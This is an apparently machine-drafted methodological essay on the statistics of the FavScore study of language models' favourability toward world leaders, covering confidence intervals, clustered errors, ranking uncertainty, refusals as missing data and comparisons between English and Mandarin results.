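Suppose Grok 3 Beta gives 12 usable answers about a leader in Mandarin, and all of them are "approve". The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is zero, so the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.33. Taken literally, this interval means we know the leader's true score exactly, even though we have fewer answers for this leader than for almost anyone else. Student's *t* doesn't widen the interval, because its multiplier of 2.20 is applied to a standard error of zero.

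The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It applies to a share, such as the share of answers that are "approve". The usual interval estimates the standard error from the observed share, and so gets zero when the share is 100%. Wilson's method instead asks which true shares are compatible with the observed one, using the standard error that each of those true shares would imply. When all *n* answers are the same, the lower limit is simply

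*n* / (*n* + 1.96²),

which is 12/15.84 = 76% for 12 answers, and the upper limit is 100%. If the model's other possible answers are all "disapprove", a share of 76% corresponds to a score of 0.17, so the interval is 0.17 to 0.33.

That still leaves out the strong options. Twelve mild approvals aren't enough to rule out a score of 0.01, if the remaining 24% were "strongly disapprove", or 0.50, if they were "strongly approve".

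*Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models cheaply, describes the same collapse for Student's *t* and for the bootstrap, which is based on resampling. It recommends reading a standard error of zero as a fact about the sample, not as proof that the population has no variation. Intervals based on the range of possible scores don't collapse, but they can be too wide to be useful. The simplest, from Hoeffding's inequality, is ±0.78 on FavScore's scale for 12 answers and ±0.43 for 39.

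### How often the intervals miss

A collapse to zero is the extreme case of a wider problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often intervals contain the truth when there are few questions. CLT stands for central limit theorem. Their main simulation works like this:

1. Draw a model's true accuracy at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
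2. Generate right and wrong answers to 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions at that accuracy.
3. Calculate an interval with each method and check whether it contains the true accuracy.
4. Repeat this for 100 true accuracies, with 200 sets of answers for each of the four sample sizes, which makes 80,000 sets in all.

Nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every sample size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary and contained the true value more than 95% of the time.

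Miller considers the central limit theorem adequate when there are many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree about tests with thousands. They decline to say how many questions make the normal approximation safe, because that depends on the data, but the full title of their paper warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred, and a FavScore has at most 39.

In the simulation, every answer was right or wrong, and the normal approximation is worst when the true accuracy is close to 0 or 1. FavScore offers four options, but a model that used only the two mild ones would produce the same kind of data, with "approve" in place of "right". For such a model, the coverage of the usual 95% interval can be calculated from the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in a series of coin tosses).

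| True share of "approve" | True score | Coverage with 12 answers | Coverage with 39 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07 | 90% | 93% |
| 90% | 0.27 | 71% | 91% |
| 95% | 0.30 | 46% | 86% |

The intervals are only slightly too narrow for a leader with mixed answers, like the imaginary one, but they are much worse when nearly all answers are the same. If the true share of "approve" answers is 95%, all 12 answers will be "approve" more than half of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point. With the same true share and number of answers, Wilson's method produces intervals that contain the true share 98% of the time.

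Ministral-8B's high averages in Mandarin suggest that one-sided answers may be common in the FavScore data. If some of those answers used the strong options, the answers would vary more, and a collapse would usually be less likely.

Arawjo's simulations come closer to FavScore because they include answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with sample sizes between 15 and 100. For the mean of such answers, Arawjo recommends a "logit-t" interval, which uses Student's *t* on a log-odds scale and so can't extend below 1 or above 5. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 answers, so it would give no interval for the typical leader in Grok's Mandarin results.

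### Questions that overlap

All the methods so far treat the 39 questions as independent draws from the pool, but some of the questions are near-duplicates. A model that approves of a leader on one question will almost certainly approve on its near-duplicate, so the second answer adds little information. If the 39 questions were 13 groups of three near-identical ones, the imaginary leader's interval would be ±0.24 instead of ±0.14.

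The interval is too narrow only if answers to related questions are more alike than answers to two questions picked at random from the pool. Answers about a well-liked leader will all be favourable, but this doesn't make the interval wrong, because that shared tendency is what the score should measure.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. Sort the questions into related groups, or clusters, and let *D* be the sum of the differences (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) within one cluster. Then

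clustered standard error = √(sum of *D*² over all clusters) / *n*.

If the answers in a cluster all lie on the same side of the mean, their differences from it add up to a large *D*, which increases the standard error. Most of the differences cancel if the answers are unrelated. In Miller's examples with real models, the clustered standard error was 1.1 times the plain one for a test based on school reading exams, 1.9 times for mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3 times for another test with many questions on each passage.

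FavScore's five categories are far too few to use as clusters, although they look like natural ones. The table divides the imaginary leader's 39 answers among the categories in two ways, without changing the answers.

| Category | Questions | Mean, division P | Mean, division Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 4 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Policy approval | 10 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Traits | 17 | +0.33 | +0.06 |
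| Affect | 4 | −0.50 | +0.17 |
| Future outlook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Plain standard error** | | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| **Clustered standard error** | | 0.13 | 0.02 |

In division P, the 17 trait questions account for almost three-quarters of the sum under the square root, so the result is close to an estimate from a single observation. In division Q, the category means happen to be similar, so the formula gives an implausibly small standard error. With only one cluster it would always give zero, because the differences from the mean cancel. Miller's three tests have between 250 and 1,045 clusters. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. With small samples, the clustered standard error didn't give correct coverage there either, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did.

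The interval could arguably be narrower. If any future version of FavScore would have the same five categories in the same proportions, only the choice of questions within each category is left to chance, and the standard error for division P falls from 0.13 to 0.06. Which figure is more appropriate depends on which other questionnaires we want the result to apply to.

A more practical approach is to form many small clusters of questions that clearly overlap, such as the three forecasts for the next twelve months. Researchers could choose the clusters from the questions' wording before looking at any answers, or by checking which questions have correlated answers across all the leaders.

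### Intervals for the most extreme leaders

The FavScore paper has 16 charts with error bars, one for each model and language. Each shows the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring leaders. An ordinary confidence interval is least reliable for these leaders, because a leader can reach the top of a list through a high true score, luck, or both.

Suppose a model's true score were the same for all 196 leaders, and the measured scores differed only by chance, with a standard error of 0.072. Even with valid 95% intervals, about ten of the 196 would miss the true score, five too high and five too low. These would be roughly the ten leaders in the chart. The top leader's score would typically be about 0.20 above the true score, which would put the true score outside the ±0.14 interval.

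Real differences between leaders make the problem smaller. The standard correction, called shrinkage, moves each score towards the average of all leaders:

corrected score = average + *w* × (score − average), where *w* = true variance / (true variance + standard error²).

The true variance is the variance of the leaders' true scores, which researchers can estimate from the spread of the measured scores. If the average score is 0.10 and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, a leader who scores 0.50 on 39 answers has *w* = 0.81 and a corrected score of 0.43. If the same score came from 12 answers, *w* would be 0.57 and the corrected score 0.33. Scores based on few answers vary more, so leaders with many refusals are more likely to land at the top or bottom of the list by chance.

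The order within the charts is even less certain. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three weren't statistically significant after a correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the nine models. Ranking 196 leaders involves 19,110 comparisons. If we treat two leaders' scores as independent, with a standard error of 0.072 each, they would have to differ by about 0.48 to pass the strictest step of the same correction. Comparing the leaders question by question would usually reduce the required difference, but probably not enough to separate third place from fourth.

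### Other ways to measure the uncertainty

The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error. A program draws 39 answers at random from the 39 recorded ones, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates their mean. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the means as the confidence interval.

The bootstrap adds little for a plain average. It estimates the spread from the same answers as the formula does, and its standard error is about 1% smaller than the formula's for 39 answers and 4% smaller for 12. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages, and Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 observations. For right/wrong data, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding a few invented observations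 (pseudo-counts) before resampling, so that the interval can't shrink to a single point. The bootstrap is more useful with complicated designs. For example, Chandrahas's software can resample whole clusters instead of single answers.

Bayesian intervals start from a prior, an assumption about which results are plausible before any answers come in. Bowyer and colleagues describe a model for four categories that suits FavScore well, although they use it for a different purpose. Using their uniform prior is equivalent to adding one extra answer to each option. The imaginary leader's counts of 2, 13, 22 and 2 become 3, 14, 23 and 3, which gives a score of 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.07, almost the same as before.

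The prior matters more for the leader with 12 approvals. The counts become 1, 1, 13 and 1, and the score falls from 0.33 to 0.25, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.44. This width is sensible, but the uniform prior treats strong and mild answers as equally likely, which is doubtful for most language models. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a similar method that accepts any set of category values, including −1, −1/3, +1/3 and +1, and can take its prior from earlier results. For FavScore, the prior could come from the same model's answers about all the other leaders.

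All of these methods use one set of answers to one version of the prompt, so measuring the effect of its wording requires new requests, with the questions and template reworded each time.

| Method | Choice of questions | Chance in the replies | Wording of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, Student's *t*, bootstrap or Bayesian interval from one run | yes, if the pool makes sense | mixed in with the choice of questions | no |
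| Repeated runs of the same prompt above zero temperature | no | yes | no |
| Repeated runs with paraphrases above zero temperature | no | yes | yes |

To combine the error from the prompt's wording with the error from the choice of questions, a researcher can calculate the whole score separately for each version of the prompt and take the standard deviation of the results. Suppose it is 0.05. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, and the standard error for a score from one version is √(0.072² + 0.05²) = 0.088. The imaginary leader's interval widens from ±0.14 to ±0.17.

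Adding questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from the template. With 390 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions would fall to 0.023, but the standard error from the template would still be 0.05, and the interval would still be ±0.11. Averaging over ten versions of the template would reduce the 0.05 to 0.016. None of these intervals accounts for mistakes such as using an out-of-date name or forgetting to reverse the scores for the questions about anger and fear.

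## Refusals and answers that avoid a position

The scores and intervals reported so far use only the questions that a model answered. In the FavScore study, about 13% of questions produced no usable answer, and the share was far higher for some models. Many of the usable answers came with an explanation that declined to judge the leader.

Structural refusals, which contain no usable answer in the required format, are easy to find because the script can't parse them. Semantic refusals are harder to detect because the model picks one of the four options but declines to take a position in its explanation. A script that reads only the option counts it towards the score like any other answer.

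To find semantic refusals, Piedrahita and colleagues gave a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the original question and the full reply, and had it classify the reply as "complete refusal", "hedging/deflecting" or "direct answer". They say Gemini read about 10% of the parsed replies. The published percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which fits a sample of 500 replies per model and language. A sample of that size would be 7% of Llama 4 Maverick's parsed replies in English but 21% of Grok 3 Beta's in Mandarin, because Grok gave so few. With 500 replies, chance alone could shift a percentage by about four points.

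| Model | Structural refusals, English | Structural refusals, Mandarin | Direct answers among parsed replies, English | Direct answers among parsed replies, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 8.0% | 89% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 33.9% | 73% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0.4% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 24.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.3% | 68.5% | 100% | 97% |
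| DeepSeek V3 | 0.5% | 12.9% | 98% | 89% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.4% | 1.6% | 100% | 99% |
| Ministral-8B | 3.6% | 0.04% | 99% | 98% |

Llama gave no structural refusals, but it hedged in a quarter of its English replies and half of its Mandarin ones. Claude gave structural refusals and also hedged. In Mandarin, a third of its replies had no usable answer. Of the rest, 24% were complete refusals and 43% were hedges, so only about 22% of all the Mandarin questions led to a direct answer.

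These hedged answers can dominate a score. Claude's Mandarin average for authoritarian leaders was 0.09. Suppose that 67% of the answers behind it avoided a position, as in the sample. Claude's direct answers would then have averaged −0.39 if it picked "approve" every time it avoided a position, or +0.96 if it picked "disapprove" every time. The first case is plausible and would turn a mildly favourable score into a clearly unfavourable one, while the second is hard to believe. The researchers could check this by averaging the direct answers separately.

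The judge's work also needs checking. Piedrahita and colleagues had people review it for role models, but they report no such review for refusals. Gemini also judged its own replies. It was shown the chosen option as well, which may make a vague reply look more direct than it is. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, checked its automatic labels against reviewers' labels. Pairs of reviewers labelled 390 replies without seeing the automatic labels, which matched theirs 97% of the time.

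### Broken replies and deliberate refusals

The structural count combines formatting errors and deliberate refusals. The paper says these failures often come from "safety-related interruptions", but doesn't say how many do.

The F-scale required the same two JSON fields as the leader questions. None of Grok's 90 Mandarin replies to the F-scale (30 statements, three runs each) failed, compared with 68.5% on the leader questions. Grok could evidently write valid JSON in Mandarin, so most of its failures probably had to do with the subject. This doesn't show that the model itself declined. A safety filter outside the model may have cut off the reply, or explanations about politicians may have contained more quotation marks, which can break JSON.

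A better record would keep the reason for each failure. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and sorted the refusals into three types:

- An error refusal is an error message from the server instead of a reply.
- A canned refusal is a fixed text that comes back word for word for many different people.
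- A generated refusal is one that the model words itself.

The first two suggest a filter around the model, and the third suggests the model's own training. Only DeepSeek and Gemini produced error refusals, and Gemini produced far more of them with its default safety filters on. A model's refusal rate can therefore differ considerably depending on how researchers access it.

Some generated refusals only meant that the model didn't know the person. This probably also happened in the FavScore study, where DeepSeek refused 41 questions in English. The paper reports that, among refusals about leaders with a known regime type, 60.9% were about authoritarian leaders and 39.1% about democratic ones. With at most 41 refusals in total, those percentages are only possible if 14 were about authoritarian leaders and 9 about democratic ones. The other 18 must be about the 22 leaders without a known regime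 type, most of whom govern very small states. These leaders make up 11% of the list but account for 44% of DeepSeek's English refusals, which suggests that the model refused these questions more often because it didn't know the leader than because it was being cautious.

Searching replies for typical refusal phrases can miss some refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) searched for phrases such as "I can't", but the first version of the search missed 20 refusals in which the model had used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 were replies to prompts about North Koreans. Correcting the error raised the measured refusal rate for those prompts from 1.15 to 1.76 times the rate for prompts about Americans.

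### Does an even split make refusals harmless?

Piedrahita and colleagues argue that leaving refusals out is unlikely to bias their results, because refusals are not systematically associated with either authoritarian or democratic leaders. Of Claude's English refusals, 49.1% concerned authoritarian leaders and 50.9% democratic ones. The two groups of leaders are nearly the same size, so their refusal rates were nearly the same too.

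This isn't true of every model. In Mandarin, 64% of GPT-4o's refusals concerned democratic leaders. If its overall refusal rate of 8% applies to the two groups combined, it refused about 10% of the questions about democratic leaders and 6% of those about authoritarian ones.

Even equal rates don't make the exclusion safe. Let *r* be the share of questions refused, *A* the average of the answers given, and *M* the average that the missing answers would have had. Then

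- true score = (1 − *r*)*A* + *rM*,
- published score − true score = *r*(*A* − *M*).

The error depends on how many answers are missing and how much they differ from the given ones. When we subtract one group's score from the other's, equal refusal rates cancel the error only if the missing answers also differ from the given ones by the same amount and in the same direction in both groups.

Suppose a model refuses a third of the questions about democratic leaders and a third of those about authoritarian leaders. For democratic leaders, the answers it gives average 0.05, and the missing ones would have averaged the same. For authoritarian leaders, the answers it gives average −0.10, but the missing ones would have averaged −0.60 because the model refuses where its judgements would be harshest. The published gap between the groups is then 0.15, while the true gap is 0.32. In other cases, refusals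 could just as well make the published gap too large.

An even split between groups also doesn't show which questions a model refuses. If Claude mostly declined to judge leaders' characters but answered questions about their policies, its FavScore would measure something different from Llama's. The paper doesn't break down refusals by question.

Refusals may also fall unevenly on leaders of countries with the same regime type. Ricciuti (2025), in *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, had four models vote 100 times in each of ten imaginary elections between a left-wing and a right-wing politician. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to vote 94 times in the French election, once in the German one and never in the Romanian one. FavScore's list puts all ten countries in the democratic group, so a comparison of regime types would miss these differences.

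GPT-4o refused 93 times for Poland and chose the left-wing candidate the other seven times. Ricciuti's table lists the left as the winner, although the result should have been "refused" under the paper's own rule. Seven votes out of 100 runs are weak evidence that the model prefers the left-wing candidate.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, declined to predict exit-poll answers about Kamala Harris but not about her opponent, Donald Trump. The paper warns that leaving out such cases may select for models that are more willing to give confident figures.

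### Why the answers are missing

Statisticians call data missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on things the researcher has recorded. The name is a little misleading, because the gaps can follow a clear pattern. For example, a model might refuse most questions about policy and few about character. The researcher can correct for this if the refused policy questions would have received the same kinds of answers as the ones it answered.

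Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing answer itself, even among otherwise similar questions. For example, a model that answered every question about a leader might choose "strongly disapprove" 9 times, "disapprove" 12 times and "approve" 18 times, giving a score of −7/39 = −0.18. If the model declines only the nine questions it would have answered with "strongly disapprove", the remaining 30 answers average 2/30 = +0.07, and it appears to rate the leader slightly favourably.

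If the model had instead skipped nine questions at random, the expected score would still be −0.18. Either way, the researcher sees 30 answers and nine gaps, and can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right. Pollsters face the same problem with people who don't respond, and call it nonignorable nonresponse. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) deals with it for ordered answers like those in FavScore.

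Researchers can investigate a chatbot's missing answers more easily than a pollster can investigate a person's, because they can ask the same question many times. At temperatures above zero, a model that refuses a question in six out of ten runs still answers it in four. If the answers to often-refused questions are much harsher than the answers to other questions, the missing answers are probably not random. Researchers could also add a line to the prompt that insists on an answer, then examine the answers to questions the model had refused. The added line may change the model's opinions, so they should first test it on questions that the model already answers.

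### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the gaps, we can still calculate how low or high a score could be. Replace every refusal with −1 for the lower bound, then with +1 for the upper bound:

- lower bound = (1 − *r*)*A* − *r*
- upper bound = (1 − *r*)*A* + *r*

Claude's English answers about authoritarian leaders averaged −0.094, and it refused 32.95% of all questions. If that refusal rate applies to these questions, the answers it gave contribute 0.6705 × (−0.094) = −0.063 to the overall average. The refused questions could raise or lower that figure by up to 0.33, so the average could be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.27.

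The table does the same for three other cases. It applies each model's overall refusal rate to both groups because the paper doesn't give separate rates.

| Model and language | Refused | Authoritarian leaders | Democratic leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.73% | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 15.87% | −0.28 to 0.04 | −0.16 to 0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, English | 32.95% | −0.39 to 0.27 | −0.29 to 0.37 |
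| Grok 3 Beta, Mandarin | 68.50% | −0.69 to 0.68 | −0.61 to 0.76 |

GPT-4o's bounds change very little, so it rates democratic leaders higher whatever the missing answers were. The other models' ranges overlap, so the missing answers could change which leaders they rate higher.

In the worst case for the ranking, every refused question about a democratic leader counts as −1 and every refused question about an authoritarian leader counts as +1. Democratic leaders then stay ahead only if the published gap is larger than 2*r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the refusal rate. For a gap of 0.15, the refusal rate must be below 7%. Six of the eight models meet this condition in English (all except Claude and Gemini), but only Llama, Qwen and Ministral meet it in Mandarin.

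The test is very strict because it assumes that every missing answer would have been extreme praise for an autocrat or extreme criticism of a democrat, which is unlikely for any model. It is more informative to calculate how far the missing answers would have to favour authoritarian leaders to erase the gap. For Claude in English, they would have to do so by 0.30 on average, which is twice the size of the published gap and in the opposite direction. For Gemini, the figure is 0.74. Neither is likely, so both results look robust, especially Gemini's. For Grok in Mandarin, a difference of only 0.11 would be enough, so its published gap is weak evidence.

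All of these calculations count semantic refusals as real answers. If we also discard the replies that the judge labelled complete refusals, the share of missing answers for Claude in Mandarin rises from 34% to about 50%.

### What to do about refusals

The simplest remedy is to report the refusal rate as a separate result for each leader and category of question. Otherwise, differences in refusals can be missed. Kashif and colleagues asked three small models about people with mental health conditions, described as American or North Korean. In one set of questions, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused. Seven automatic tools for measuring bias scored the replies, but none identified the difference in Llama's refusals, because each tool scores one reply at a time.

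Running the tools on the refusals as well made the results more misleading. One word-list method scored polite refusals as clean because they contain no offensive words, so the group that was refused more often looked less badly treated than it had when refusals were left out. Another word list seemed to detect the difference, but only because it included "can", which occurs in "I can't". Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from the bias in completed answers, with a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

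Scoring a refusal as neutral, or zero, causes a similar problem. It multiplies every score by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the refusal rate, so Claude's English gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10 and Grok's Mandarin gap from 0.25 to 0.08. The models that refuse most look the most even-handed. Scoring refusals as zero does make sense for estimating how much praise or criticism the average reply contains, because a user who gets a refusal reads neither.

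Another option is to compare only questions answered in both conditions, such as English and Mandarin. Both scores then use the same questions, but very few may remain. If Claude's refusals in the two languages were independent, about 17 of the 39 questions per leader would remain. Requiring an answer from all eight models in both languages would leave two or three. Refusals probably overlap, so the real numbers would be higher, but the refusals of the model that refuses most often would still determine which questions count for all eight.

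If a study keeps only the questions that every model answered, those questions are also likely to be the blander ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* compared ten models this way, which meant dropping eight of 53 questions. Most of the eight were about more controversial topics or specific institutions. Those may be the most interesting questions for a study of political favourability.

Weighting keeps all the answers but gives more weight to those from categories with many missing answers. Suppose a model answers only two of the ten policy questions about a leader, both with "disapprove", and its answers to the other 29 questions add up to 3. The plain average is (−0.67 + 3)/31 = 0.08. If the two policy answers stand in for all ten, the score becomes (−3.33 + 3)/39 = −0.01. This corrects the balance between categories, but it relies heavily on two answers and works only if the eight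 missing ones would have been similar. It therefore can't correct for a model that avoids certain questions because its answers would be harsh.

### Modelling avoidance separately

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* measures avoidance separately from opinion. The researchers gave six models 105 statements about American economic and social issues and let them answer freely. Another model then labelled each reply with one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

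The first stage estimates how likely a model is to avoid each statement:

probability of avoidance = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the model's general tendency to avoid statements, *β* is the value of *θ* at which a model avoids this statement half the time, and *α* is how sharply the statement separates cautious models from outspoken ones. (The paper's version has a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a misprint because the result would not be a probability.) With *α* = 2, a model one unit above *β* avoids the statement 88% of the time, and one a unit below avoids it 12% of the time. The second stage uses only the remaining answers to place each model on a left–right scale, without assuming that the four levels of agreement are evenly spaced.

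ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a position on 93% of the statements, and a very small Llama model did so on 55%. Versions that the researchers had trained to be left-wing or right-wing avoided between 0.4% and 13%. The paper concludes that earlier studies overstated the bias of ordinary chatbots by forcing them to choose. That is a fair criticism of forced choice, but a model that avoids 93% of statements in free text may still lean one way on the other 7%. Both models are also old.

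Applied to FavScore, the first stage could usefully show which leaders and questions lead to refusals. It wouldn't correct the opinion score, though, because the second stage still ignores missing answers. If a language model refuses when its rating would be harshest, the score leaves those ratings out. Correcting this would require a joint statistical model that links the chance of refusing to the answer itself, and such models depend on assumptions that the recorded answers can't fully test.

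### How often newer models decline

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most were newer than those in the FavScore study. The Board asked them about leaders and institutions in five countries that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

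Three of the study's seven questions resemble FavScore's, such as whether a leader has "done a good job", and ask for a yes or no. Models often refused these, but the refusal rates for the two groups of countries didn't differ significantly. When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, models refused 34% of requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the permissive ones. A model may therefore be equally likely to rate two leaders but much more likely to refuse to write criticism of one of them.

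The Board counted an answer as a refusal if it gave both sides without a yes or no. FavScore would count the same kind of answer as valid if it ended with one of the four options, so the two studies' refusal rates aren't comparable.

Refusal rates still vary widely between current models. On the value questions in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, GPT-5.5 refused 4.6% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% and DeepSeek V4 refused 1.2%. Few of those questions concern politicians, so refusal rates on questions about leaders could be quite different.

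DeepSeek's low rate may seem surprising, because Chinese models have a reputation for refusing political questions. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that Chinese models refused far more of 145 political questions than models from elsewhere, and that the difference was smaller for less sensitive questions. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a report from the Asia research institute CEIAS, gives refusal rates of 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones.

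Whether the question concerns China seems to matter most. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with peaceful political activities, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was Beijing or Shanghai than when it was Washington or Atlanta. The comparison between Chinese and American models as groups was much less clear and depended on which models were included. When the researchers asked in Chinese, the Chinese models shifted from refusing towards deflecting, so counting only plain refusals would understate how often they avoided the question.

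The best evidence on individual politicians is older. Noels and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused to describe Chinese figures more often than figures from other regions. For example, DeepSeek declined to say anything about the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused, but it left out widely reported facts more often than most models.

The FavScore paper reports total refusals but not refusals for each leader. DeepSeek refused only 14 English questions across all the authoritarian leaders, so it gave a usable answer to at least 25 of the 39 about Xi Jinping. In Mandarin it refused about 985 questions, so it could have refused all 39 about Xi. If it did, he has no Mandarin score from DeepSeek, and its Mandarin average for authoritarian leaders covers 85 people instead of 86.

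## Comparing groups of leaders, models and languages

Each leader has one score per model and language, averaged over the questions the model answered. To compare regimes, Piedrahita and colleagues averaged these scores separately for the 86 authoritarian and the 88 democratic leaders. The table gives both averages, the regime gap (the democratic average minus the authoritarian one) and the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart the two groups' scores are.

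| Model | English: auth. | English: dem. | Gap | Distance | Mandarin: auth. | Mandarin: dem. | Gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.028 | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.002 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.102 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.094 | 0.055 | 0.149 | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.199 | 0.105 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.059 | 0.208 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.224 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.146 | −0.006 | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
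| Grok 3 Beta | −0.046 | 0.191 | 0.237 | 0.237 | −0.008 | 0.239 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.025 | 0.202 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.155 | 0.201 | 0.046 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.085 | 0.109 | 0.194 | 0.196 | 0.083 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.134 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.208 | −0.021 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.277 | 0.314 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Democratic leaders have the higher average in all 16 cases. Claude's figures in both languages and Grok's in Mandarin deserve less weight because those models refused many questions.

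### A narrower gap and a higher level

According to the paper's summary, democratic and authoritarian leaders get closer scores in Mandarin. This is true of six models, but for Gemini and Grok the gap grew slightly, by about 0.01 each. The scores also changed in another way, which is easier to see from the differences between the two languages.

| Model | Change, authoritarian | Change, democratic | Change in gap |
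|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.19 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.09 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.20 | +0.21 | +0.01 |
| Grok 3 Beta | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.13 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.17 | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Ministral-8B | +0.48 | +0.34 | −0.15 |

In most models, both groups scored higher in Mandarin. Averaged over the eight models, authoritarian leaders gained 0.17 and democratic leaders 0.10, and the gap between the groups shrank by only 0.06. The models therefore did rate authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin, but Gemini's ratings of democratic leaders rose as much as its ratings of authoritarian ones. DeepSeek and Llama fit the paper's account best, since their authoritarian averages rose and their democratic ones hardly changed.

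A general rise in leaders' ratings in Mandarin could come from models using the scale differently. In FavScore a yes nearly always counts as favourable, and on the F-scale agreement always counts as authoritarian. All eight models also scored higher on the F-scale in Mandarin. A model that is more likely to answer yes in Mandarin would score higher on both measures without any change in its political leaning. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama's F-scale score rose the most, by 1.07 points out of a possible five, but its ratings of leaders rose much less than Ministral's or Gemini's.

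### What the Wasserstein distance adds

The Wasserstein distance between two groups of scores is the smallest average distance we must move one group's scores to turn them into the other's. If the groups are the same size, we can calculate it by sorting both lists, pairing the lowest score with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, and averaging the absolute differences.

| | Authoritarian scores | Democratic scores | Gap | Wasserstein distance |
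|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group higher | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One group more spread out | −0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the upper row, every score has to move by 0.2, so the distance equals the gap between the averages. In the lower row, the averages are the same, and only the distance shows that the groups differ. The distance would be useful if a model rated some autocrats very highly and others very badly, because these ratings would cancel out in the average.

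FavScore's results contain little of this kind. The distance is never more than 0.014 larger than the gap in any of the 16 cases. We can also work out what the small excess represents. Let *U* be the total lead of democratic leaders over the positions in the sorted lists where they are ahead, divided by the number of positions, and let *V* be the same for authoritarian leaders. Then

- gap = *U* − *V*,
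- distance = *U* + *V*,
- *V* = (distance − gap)/2.

The largest *V* is 0.007, for DeepSeek in English. In four cases (Llama in both languages, Ministral in English and Grok in Mandarin), the gap and the distance agree to four decimal places. The lowest-rated democratic leader then scores at least as high as the lowest-rated authoritarian one, and the same holds all the way up the two lists, apart from differences too small to show after rounding. This rules out a favoured set of autocrats who score above the top-rated democratic leaders. In the other cases, the gap between the averages is generally close to the distance. The main exception is DeepSeek in Mandarin, where the distance is about a quarter larger.

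The distance has no sign, so it doesn't show which group is ahead. Chance alone also makes it positive. If scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 0.17, two groups of this size with no true difference would be about 0.03 apart on average, while their expected gap would be zero. This upward bias matters most for small values such as Ministral's 0.04 in Mandarin.

### A permutation test that doesn't match its description

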